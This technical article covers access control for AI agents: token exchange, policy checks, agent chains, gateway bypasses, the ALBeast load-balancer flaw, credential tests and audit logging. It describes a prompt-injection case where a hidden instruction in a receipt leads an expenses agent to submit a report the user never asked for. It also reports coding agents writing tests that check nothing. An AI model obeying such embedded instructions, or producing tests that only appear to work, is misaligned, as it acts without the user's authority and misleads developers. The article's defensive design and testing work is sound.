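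Red Hat calls AWS the backstop because AWS applies the session policy to every request, whatever the agent does. This protects against a misbehaving agent, but less well against a faulty gateway, because the gateway writes the session policy. If the gateway mistakenly included the HR folder, AWS would enforce that policy, and the only remaining limit would be the AWS role behind the credentials. That role therefore shouldn't have access to folders that no agent needs.

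### Should an agent inherit all the user's rights?

The alternative is to let an agent do whatever its user may do. This needs no list of rights for each agent, and the agent never fails halfway through a job because an administrator forgot to add a permission. It is also the default when an agent sends only the user's token.

The drawback is that any fault in the agent puts all of the user's rights at risk, including Alice's rights to delete reports and approve her team's. If the agent were limited to the intersection of its own rights and Alice's, a compromised expenses agent could read reports but not approve them.

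The intersection helps only if the agent's rights are narrower than the user's. In Red Hat's example, Alice and `summarizer-tech` have the same two departments, so the intersection removes none of her access and doesn't protect her. Departments are also too coarse to separate reading from deleting. For the expenses agent, a list of actions such as `reports:read` would protect Alice better.

Red Hat's engine also denies every agent request that has no user. That would block the nightly calendar digest described earlier, which runs without one. A gateway that runs such jobs needs a separate rule for them and an explicit null in the `user` field, so that nobody mistakes the service account for a person.

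### A permitted action that Alice didn't ask for

Suppose the company lets the expenses agent submit reports as well as read them. Alice asks it to read her March reports. One of the attached receipts contains a hidden instruction to submit her unfinished April report, and the agent follows it. The policy engine allows the request because both tokens are genuine, the agent may act for Alice, and both Alice and the agent have the right to submit her reports.

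*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that influences an agent's decision from information that grants authority. An agent can learn from a receipt how much Alice spent, but the receipt can't authorize the agent to submit anything. The tokens look the same whether the agent is following Alice's request or the receipt, so the gateway can't use them to tell which one the agent is following.

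One remedy is to compare each action with the user's original request. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a system that fixes the user's intent in advance and runs this comparison alongside an OPA policy check. In one example, the policy check would let the agent delete `sales-report.pdf` because the user is allowed to, but the intent check blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. In another, the agent tries to read a different team's private report. The intent check would allow this because it seems consistent with the user's request to read a report, but the policy check blocks it.

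Defining the intent is difficult when the request is vague. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not know which resources it needs until it sees intermediate results. If the recorded intent is too narrow, the agent can't finish legitimate work, and if it is too broad, the check blocks little. The approach probably works best for short, well-defined jobs like reading one month's reports.

The system can ask Alice to approve risky actions. A confirmation box in the agent's interface is not enough, because the gateway has only the agent's report that she clicked it. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues require a confirmation to be tied to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server could send a prompt to Alice's phone and issue a token for submitting the April report only after she approves. They mention an existing OpenID protocol for such prompts but acknowledge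 that it fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a job. An approval may also no longer apply if the agent queues a message and the recipient's contact details change before it is sent.

When these measures fail, narrow credentials limit the damage. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a chat agent shared by sales and finance departments. To read the customer database, the agent exchanges the employee's signed ID token for temporary credentials that work only for that employee's department. A malicious instruction in a sales employee's session can't make the agent read finance records, because AWS would deny the request. The agent's document search is less strictly isolated because the agent's own code adds the department filter. A bug in that code could expose the other department's documents, so AWS suggests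 separate document collections where stricter isolation matters.

### Forwarding the token, exchanging it or signing a header

Once the policy engine has allowed Alice's request, the gateway has to call the expense service, here https://expenses.example.com. The gateway can identify Alice to the service in three main ways:

| What the gateway sends | Audience | What a thief could do with a copy |
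|---|---|---|
| Alice's original token | the gateway | try it at the gateway and at any service that accepts forwarded tokens |
| An exchanged token | the expense service | use it at the expense service |
| A header signed by the gateway | the expense service | use it at the expense service, if he can reach it directly |

Forwarding the token is the simplest option, but the token's audience is the gateway, so the expense service has to ignore the audience or accept one that belongs to another server. If the payroll service does the same, anyone who breaks into the expense service can collect employees' tokens and use them to read payslips. The payroll service becomes a confused deputy because it uses its access to payslips for a caller whose token was never meant for the payroll service. Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern for a tool to forward the access token it received from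 an agent.

An exchange avoids this by giving each service a token of its own. AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents* works through an example called TravelBot, a booking assistant for two companies, Acme and Globex. It uses login servers from Okta, and the gateway exchanges the token of a user at Acme as follows:

| Claim | Token sent to the gateway | Token sent to Acme's booking service |
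|---|---|---|
| `iss` | TravelBot's authorization server | Acme's authorization server |
| `aud` | TravelBot's gateway | Acme's booking service |
| `sub` | the user | the same user |
| `cid` (client) | the application where the user signed in | AgentCore's client |
| `scp` (scopes) | sign in and call the gateway | read and write bookings |

If somebody presents this token to Globex's booking service, the audience check fails and the service returns a 401 before its application code runs.

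Two details of the new token could mislead a developer, the first being its scopes. The user in AWS's example is only allowed to read bookings, yet `scp` lists both reading and writing. Okta treats the exchange as a request from a program, so it doesn't reduce the scopes to match the user's groups. AWS solves this by adding a claim called `authorized_scopes`, which Okta computes from those groups. A service that relied on `scp` would let every read-only user change bookings.

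The `cid` claim is the other. In TravelBot's token, it identifies the client AgentCore uses for the exchange. If several agents shared that client, the booking service couldn't tell them apart. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced that the new token carries the identities of both the user and the agent, but a company that wants its services to restrict or log individual agents should inspect a real token before relying on this feature.

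Some systems have understandable reasons to forward tokens anyway. Slides from Agentic Fabriq, a company working on agent access, list limited support among identity providers as the drawback of token exchange. TrueFoundry still supports forwarding so that a company can add agent identities without reconfiguring its servers. Forwarding also needs no extra network call. AWS accepts forwarding for an agent that serves a single company if the token's audience already matches the service. This exception is reasonable because the service can check the audience normally.

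The third method suits services that the company controls but whose login server doesn't support exchanges. The gateway writes a short-lived JWT and signs it with its own key:

```
{
  "iss": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "aud": "https://expenses.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://agents.example.net",
    "sub": "expenses-agent"
  },
  "exp": 1775120520,
  "jti": "c81f20"
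}
```

The expense service needs only the gateway's public key to check the header. If the gateway accepted users from several login servers, the header would also have to include Alice's issuer. The main drawback is that anyone who stole the gateway's signing key could pose as any user to every service that trusts the gateway.

Kasselman and colleagues similarly recommend a transaction token for calls between the parts of one service. A special issuer exchanges the access token for one tied to a single transaction and its details, such as the amount of a payment. Somebody who found that token in a log couldn't use it to make a larger payment.

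### A chain of two agents

In the TrueFoundry example described earlier, Jane's planner agent calls a research agent, which gets her support tickets from Zendesk, a customer support service. Each call goes through the gateway:

| Call | User token | Agent token | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane to the planner | Jane's | none | Jane may use the planner |
| Planner to research agent | Jane's | the planner's | the planner may call the research agent and act for Jane |
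| Research agent to Zendesk | Jane's | the research agent's | the research agent may use the Zendesk server and act for Jane |

Jane's token has the right audience in every call because the gateway is always the recipient. However, both agents hold a copy, and either could try sending it without an agent token.

The planner is missing from the last row. An investigator looking at that call would see only Jane and the research agent, and would have to match the call with the previous one to learn that the planner started the search. A shared `request_id` lets the investigator match them if the gateway assigns the ID and can link each new call to the one before.

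The planner can also receive information it couldn't request itself. It doesn't need access to Zendesk, because the research agent can fetch the tickets and return them in its answer. The gateway controls this only through the rule about which agents the planner may call. An administrator who allows the planner to call the research agent should treat that permission as access to everything the research agent might return.

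Red Hat's rule is stricter, because it takes the intersection of everyone in the chain. Suppose the demonstration's Alice uses `summarizer-hr`, which may read only HR documents, and it calls `reviewer-general`, which may read everything:

```
current agent only:  {engineering, finance} ∩ {all}         = {engineering, finance}
whole chain:         {engineering, finance} ∩ {HR} ∩ {all}  = {}
```

Under the whole-chain rule, an agent can't gain access by asking a more powerful one for help. But a planner would need every right its helpers use, which could make its own rights very broad.

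TrueFoundry says that Zendesk returns Jane's tickets and enforces her permissions. Zendesk can do this if the gateway calls it with a credential that belongs to Jane. If the gateway uses a shared API key, which TrueFoundry also supports, Zendesk receives the same key for every user and can't tell which user made the request.

Uber issues a new token for every call instead. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an on-call agent to deal with an alert. The on-call agent passes the job to an investigation agent, which calls the company's MCP gateway. A central token service issues each token for one recipient, with a lifetime of minutes, and checks that the agent is registered to run on the machine making the request. The token that reaches the gateway names the engineer, the on-call agent and the investigation agent,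 in that order, and no agent reuses the engineer's credentials.

Every call requires an exchange, but Mathew and colleagues report that 99% of exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds. If an agent made thirty calls in a row and each exchange took 40 milliseconds, the total delay would be 1.2 seconds, which few people would notice in a job that also has to wait for a language model. Uber put the exchange into a standard client library so that each team wouldn't have to implement it correctly on its own.

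### Requests that bypass the gateway

An agent that can call the expense service directly bypasses all these checks, so the service has to confirm that each request came from the gateway. Red Hat does this with mutual TLS. Each service has a certificate that lasts an hour, and the receiving service checks which program is calling before it reads the token that identifies the user and agent. Someone who steals a token still needs a certificate to connect, and a compromised service can't use its certificate to forge a token.

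Amazon's AgentCore offers two restrictions, depending on how an agent's runtime authenticates callers. For a runtime that accepts JWTs, an administrator can list permitted gateways in a setting called `allowedWorkloadConfiguration`:

```
"allowedWorkloadConfiguration": {
  "hostingEnvironments": [
    {"arn": "(the gateway's AWS identifier)"}
  ]
}
```

The runtime then accepts a request only if the chain of programs that handled it includes the gateway. The administrator can also list gateways by name in a second field, `workloadIdentities`. A match in either field is enough, so filling in both can widen access but never narrow it.

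For a runtime that accepts AWS signatures, the administrator attaches a policy with two statements. One allows the gateway's AWS role to call the runtime, and the other denies everyone else. The denial also blocks callers that another policy in the same account might allow, because in AWS an explicit denial overrides any permission. AWS warns that anyone who can assume the gateway's role can still call the runtime, so the role's own settings should let only that gateway assume it.

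TrueFoundry's gateway can also call an AgentCore runtime. In TrueFoundry's setup, the gateway signs requests as a dedicated AWS user whose permissions cover only that runtime. The gateway doesn't support temporary AWS credentials for this, so it needs a long-lived access key. Anyone who stole the key could bypass the gateway until someone replaced the key.

A direct route is especially dangerous when the code behind it doesn't check tokens. AWS's sample agent reads the user's claims without verifying the token's signature, because the runtime has already verified it. This is safe only while every request has to pass through the runtime. If a developer copied the code to an ordinary web server, anyone could forge a token for "alice" and the agent would accept it.

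### ALBeast

In 2024 the security company Miggo found that many applications behind Amazon's Application Load Balancer were open to this kind of bypass, even when they did verify signatures. It named the problem ALBeast. The load balancer can sign users in and pass their details to the application in a signed header, `x-amzn-oidc-data`. AWS's sample code downloaded a public key from AWS and checked the signature. But AWS published the keys for all customers' load balancers in a region at the same address, so a valid signature showed only that some customer's load balancer had signed the header.

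An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

1. Create a load balancer in his own AWS account and connect it to a login server that he controls.
2. Sign in there as "alice", so that the load balancer creates a signed token for her.
3. Change the issuer in the load balancer's settings to the victim's login server. When the token expires after a minute, the load balancer signs a new one with the victim's issuer.
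4. Send that token straight to the victim's application.

The last step worked only if the attacker could reach the application directly, because the victim's load balancer would have discarded the attacker's header. The token had no `aud` claim that could have exposed the forgery. Its `signer` field contained the identifier of the load balancer that signed it. The attacker couldn't change this field because AWS fills it in, but Miggo found that over 95% of the implementations it looked at didn't check it.

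Miggo estimated that more than 15,000 applications were potentially vulnerable, out of 371,000 load balancers of this type found through Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Miggo based the estimate on the number of internet addresses where it detected a load balancer with the sign-in feature turned on. It didn't test whether the application behind each one checked `signer` or was directly reachable, so the estimate doesn't show how many an attacker could have broken into. Miggo considers the estimate conservative because the scan probably missed some load balancers. AWS told SecurityWeek that the true number was "significantly fewer", without giving a figure, and that it had contacted every affected customer.

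AWS denied that ALBeast was a bypass of its service, since the attack required a misconfigured application. It changed its documentation rather than the load balancer. On May 1, 2024, it added the `signer` check to its instructions and sample code. On July 19, it added advice to restrict applications to traffic from their own load balancer. AWS's *Authenticate users using an Application Load Balancer* still gives both instructions. Existing applications remained exposed until their owners acted, which was Miggo's main complaint.

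Amazon's own code had the same fault. In October 2024, AWS's *CVE-2024-10125* (2024) disclosed that a library for Microsoft's ASP.NET framework verified the token's signature but not its issuer or signer. AWS's *CVE-2024-8901* (2024) reports the same omission in an adapter that the machine learning platform Kubeflow had adopted. AWS retired both instead of fixing them, so anyone who still uses a copy has to add the missing checks.

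The load balancer has since gained a separate feature that verifies JWTs from other programs before forwarding their requests. According to AWS's *Verify JWTs using an Application Load Balancer*, it always checks the signature, issuer and expiry time, but the administrator has to configure checks for most other claims. A company that uses it in front of the expense service should add a check for `aud`.

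## Testing the gateway

A gateway that omits a check still answers ordinary requests correctly, so a tester has to send credentials the gateway should refuse. The tests below use the route `GET /reports`, which requires an agent credential and a user assertion in separate headers.

### Forty-nine pairs of credentials

Each credential can be in one of seven states. A tester can usually produce all seven without either issuer's private key:

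| State | How to produce it |
|---|---|
| Valid | request a normal token for a test agent or test user |
| Absent | leave the header out |
| Badly signed | change a character in the middle of a valid token's signature |
| Unlisted issuer | sign the same claims with a new key and publish that key at the address in `iss` |
| Wrong audience | request a token for another service, such as payroll |
| Expired | keep a valid token until a few minutes after `exp` |
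| Wrong tenant | get a token for the gateway through a second customer account at the same issuer |

The last character of an RS256 signature is a poor one to change because four of its six bits carry no data, so the altered text can decode to the same signature. Publishing the unlisted issuer's key also matters, because a gateway that downloads keys from whatever address is in `iss` will then accept the token and reveal the fault. In the running example, each issuer serves one company, so the closest test to a wrong tenant is a genuine token for an agent or person not on the gateway's lists.

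Seven states for each credential make 49 pairs. Only one pair, with both tokens valid, may reach the pair check. The gateway should refuse the other 48 with a 401 status:

| Agent credential | User assertion | Pairs | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | valid | 1 | none; the request continues |
| absent | any state | 7 | `agent_token_missing` |
| any state except absent | absent | 6 | `user_token_missing` |
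| present but bad | any state except absent | 30 | `agent_token_invalid` |
| valid | present but bad | 5 | `user_token_invalid` |

The tester should replace the policy engine with a stand-in that allows everything and counts its calls. With the real engine, a gateway could accept a forged token and still return a refusal because the engine happened to deny the request. A stand-in for the expense service can count forwarded requests in the same way. In simplified Python:

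```
STATES = ["valid", "absent", "bad_signature", "unlisted_issuer",
          "wrong_audience", "expired", "wrong_tenant"]

def expected(agent, user):
    if agent == "absent": return (401, "agent_token_missing")
    if user == "absent":  return (401, "user_token_missing")
    if agent != "valid":  return (401, "agent_token_invalid")
    if user != "valid":   return (401, "user_token_invalid")
    return (200, None)

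for agent in STATES:
    for user in STATES:
        engine.calls = service.calls = 0
        status = send(agent_token(agent), user_token(user))
        assert (status, last_log_reason()) == expected(agent, user)
        count = 1 if agent == user == "valid" else 0
        assert engine.calls == service.calls == count
```

The most informative of the 48 bad pairs are the 12 that combine one bad credential with one valid one. Suppose the gateway checks everything except the audience of user tokens. The only bad pair it accepts is a valid agent token with a user token for payroll. It still rejects all 36 pairs with two bad credentials, because it detects the bad agent token. Those 36 take very little effort to run, though, and they can expose mistakes in how a gateway combines results, such as the one in Envoy.

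A test can also pass without testing anything. *What I Learned Building an Identity Broker With Coding Agents* (Brennenstuhl, 2026) reports that early models wrote such tests for an open-source program that handles agents' identities. Developers can catch these tests by removing one check at a time and confirming that the right tests fail. For example, if a developer deletes the audience check from `verify`, which is used for both tokens, three bad requests should reach the policy engine: one with the wrong audience in the agent's token, one in the user's token, and one in both.

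If the subject check were deleted, a stranger's agent would pass `verify`, but the pair check would still refuse it with a 403 because the registry has no entry for that agent. A test that accepted any refusal would not detect the deletion, so the code above compares the exact status and reason.

### Requests outside the table

Some faults appear only with two good tokens, or when something other than a token goes wrong:

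| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The two tokens are in each other's headers | 401 |
| A request has two `Authorization` headers, one valid and one forged | 400, in either order |
| Both tokens are valid, but the registry has no entry for the pair | 403, no policy call |
| The expenses agent sends a token that the calendar agent obtained for Alice | 403, no policy call |
| The login server doesn't answer a revocation lookup | 503, no policy call |
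| The policy engine doesn't answer | 503, nothing forwarded |
| The issuer publishes a new signing key and uses it at once | accepted after one key download |
| The issuer withdraws a key, and a token signed with it arrives later | 401 once the gateway has refreshed its keys |
| The gateway's clock is 59 seconds past `exp` | accepted |
| The gateway's clock is 61 seconds past `exp` | 401 |

The fourth test covers one kind of substituted user token. To test another, a tester can put a proxy between the agent and the gateway and replace Alice's token with one that Bob gave the same agent. A gateway that requires a Workload Proof Token should return a 401. A gateway that accepts plain bearer tokens will let the request through if Bob is allowed to use the agent, so the tester should record this as a limit of the design.

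To simulate a timeout, the test server should accept the connection and then send nothing. If the tester turns the server off instead, the connection fails at once and the test never reaches the gateway's time limit. The status returned varies between gateways. In CNOE's *Comprehensive RBAC Refactor*, a design from an open-source group that builds tools for internal developer platforms, the gateway returns a 403 both when the authorization service denies a request and when that service is unavailable. This is safe, but an agent can't tell from the status whether retrying might help.

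The key rotation test needs a gateway that has already stored the old keys. The tester should also send a hundred tokens with invented `kid` values and count the key downloads. If the gateway downloads keys at most once a minute, the invented values can keep it from finding a genuine new key for up to a minute. An issuer avoids this delay by publishing each key well before using it.

For the clock tests, setting the gateway's clock is better than waiting, because a slow test machine can turn 59 seconds into 60. The `nbf` claim needs the same pair of tests in the other direction, with tokens that become valid 59 and 61 seconds from now.

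The tester should also try to call the expense service without going through the gateway. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* describes a similar test, in which a program in an unauthorized part of a cluster tried to call an agent. The program got a connection reset and no HTTP status. The reset showed that the network layer had blocked the caller, whereas a 403 would have meant that the request had reached software that reads HTTP.

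### Claude Tag's connection check

Anthropic runs a small test of this kind when a company connects a gateway to Claude Tag. The administrator first ticks a box to confirm that the gateway checks each token's subject. Then, as Anthropic's *Connect a gateway* explains, the console sends two empty `POST` requests to the gateway's address, with no path:

| Token in the request | Required answer |
|---|---|
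| Correct in every way, except that the subject belongs to another organization | 401 or 403 |
| The company's reserved test agent, called the Control subject | a success status (2xx) |

Both requests are necessary because a gateway that refused every token would pass the first, and one that accepted every genuine Anthropic token would pass the second.

In Anthropic's sample gateway, the administrator lists the test agent with `allowed_services: []`, so it can't access any service. The address that receives the check has to only verify the token and report whether it accepts the subject. In the running example, this address would need its own entry in the route configuration that requires only an agent credential, because Claude Tag sends no user assertion.

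A redirect fails the check, and so does a 503 from a gateway that can't download Anthropic's keys. The console shows the same message for every failure, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot federated cloud access*, so the gateway's log is the quickest way to find the cause. If the log shows a success status for the foreign token, the subject check is missing or wrong.

The check covers only two of the seven states, valid and wrong tenant, and only for the agent's token. Both test tokens have genuine signatures and the right audience, and neither has expired, so a gateway that read the subject without verifying any signature could pass. The console also doesn't use the test agent's token at a service, so it can't detect whether an administrator gave the agent access by mistake. A gateway that lists only the Control subject also passes, but then refuses all the company's real agents.

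An administrator can skip the check by entering a reason, for example when the gateway isn't reachable from the internet yet. The console then shows "Skipped" in its list of gateways. A "Passed" result can be out of date because entering the address again repeats the check without changing the stored result. To replace the stored result, the administrator has to remove the gateway and connect it again.

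Anthropic offers no other way to get a test token, so a company that uses Claude Tag has to run most of the 49 pairs against a copy of its gateway that trusts a test issuer. The sample gateway's offline tests can serve as a starting point. For a final test of the live connection, an administrator can ask Claude in a Slack channel to make a small read through the gateway, then look for the agent's subject in the gateway's log. A direct message won't work because a session there runs under a person's account and has no agent identity.

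### Two users and two agents

Testing with one user and one agent can't show whether the gateway uses both names. In the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Agentic Security & Identity* (2026), Alejandro Saucedo deploys an identity design on a cluster to test it. The set-up has two users, two agents, a tool, a model and a third-party service. One of the users, also called Alice, belongs to a group called `researchers`. Both users work for the same company, so the set-up has no second tenant and can't test the tenant boundary.

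Two users and two agents are enough to test the pair check if the tester chooses the permissions carefully. In the running example, a test registry could contain only two entries, Alice with the expenses agent and Bob with the calendar agent:

| | Expenses agent | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | allowed | refused |
| Bob | refused | allowed |

A gateway that ignores the agent returns the same decision for Alice in both columns, and one that ignores the user returns the same decision for Alice and Bob within a column. The pattern also catches a subtler fault, where the gateway checks that the user may use some agent and that the agent may act for some user, but not that this user may use this agent. Alice and Bob both pass the first check and both agents pass the second, so the gateway would allow all four requests.

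If the registry instead allowed Alice with both agents and refused Bob with both, a gateway that checked only the user would return the correct result in all four cases.

The tester can then add identities that have valid credentials but few rights. CNOE defines six named test identities, including an administrator, a user with no role and a service account, and reuses them in three sets of tests. In the running example, a user with no role should pass both token checks and get a 403 from the policy engine, provided the registry permits the pair. A service account's token in the user header should get a 401.

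The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety also publishes an agent platform for Kubernetes, described in *K8s Agent OS (KAOS)*. The platform verifies the user and the acting agent at every step and refuses requests when the policy engine is unavailable. But its security features are off until an administrator turns them on, so after installing any gateway, it is worth sending one request with no credentials before running the longer tests.

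### What the log should contain

An investigator may need to explain a gateway's decision months later, when the tokens have expired and the rules have changed. Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a company that ran agents on Kubernetes and couldn't tell from the audit log alone who had done what, or why. The company traced the problem to its audit settings.

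For Alice's request, the gateway could log:

```
{
  "time": "2026-04-02T09:01:12Z",
  "request_id": "r-5821",
  "parent_request_id": null,
  "action": "reports:read",
  "resource": "expense-report alice 2026-03",
  "agent": "https://agents.example.net expenses-agent",
  "agent_token_jti": "e20b44",
  "user": "https://login.example.com alice",
  "user_token_jti": "7f3a91",
  "user_token_client": "expenses-agent",
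  "checks": {
    "agent_token": "valid",
    "user_token": "valid",
    "pair": "valid",
    "revocation": "valid"
  },
  "gateway_config": "version 112",
  "policy": "version 48",
  "decision": "allow",
  "status": 200
}
```

The two version numbers let the investigator find the rules that applied at 09:01. The gateway should write `not_run` in the `checks` field when it skips a check, because an empty field could also mean that logging failed. When agents call each other, `parent_request_id` links a call to the one that caused it.

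An opaque token has no serial number that the gateway can read, so the gateway can log the token's SHA-256 hash instead. An investigator who later finds a leaked token can hash it and search the logs for its uses. After running the 49 pairs, the tester can check that no JWTs have reached the logs by searching the logs for `eyJ`. Nearly every JWT begins with those letters, which encode the opening of its JSON header. The search should include the logs of any proxy in front of the gateway.

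The services behind the gateway usually can't fill gaps in this record. ZITADEL, which sells login software, points out in *AI Agent Identity* that most of these services never log which application called them, and it recommends recording both the agent and the user at the gateway.

### Signs that a check is off

If a kind of refusal disappears from the logs, the gateway may have stopped making that check. For example, user tokens that last ten minutes often expire in the middle of a job, so a busy gateway refuses some every day. If the daily count of `user_token_invalid` falls from 200 to zero just after a configuration change, the gateway has probably stopped checking user tokens. Counting successes won't catch this, because a placeholder rule that allows everything produces the same "access granted" entries as a real rule.

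Another sign is a service starting to receive every call from a single caller. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, attributes this to running every call under the agent's service account. On an agent route, a rising share of entries with a user but no agent suggests the opposite fault.

These signs appear only after real requests have gone through unchecked. A company can find out sooner by sending the twelve requests, each with one bad credential, to the live gateway every few minutes. The test needs a test user and a test agent that may act together but have no access to any data. A request with valid tokens for both should reach the policy engine and get a 403, while the twelve bad requests should get a 401. If someone turns off the audience check, the request with a payroll token will get a 403 instead, which reveals the fault without exposing anyone's reports.
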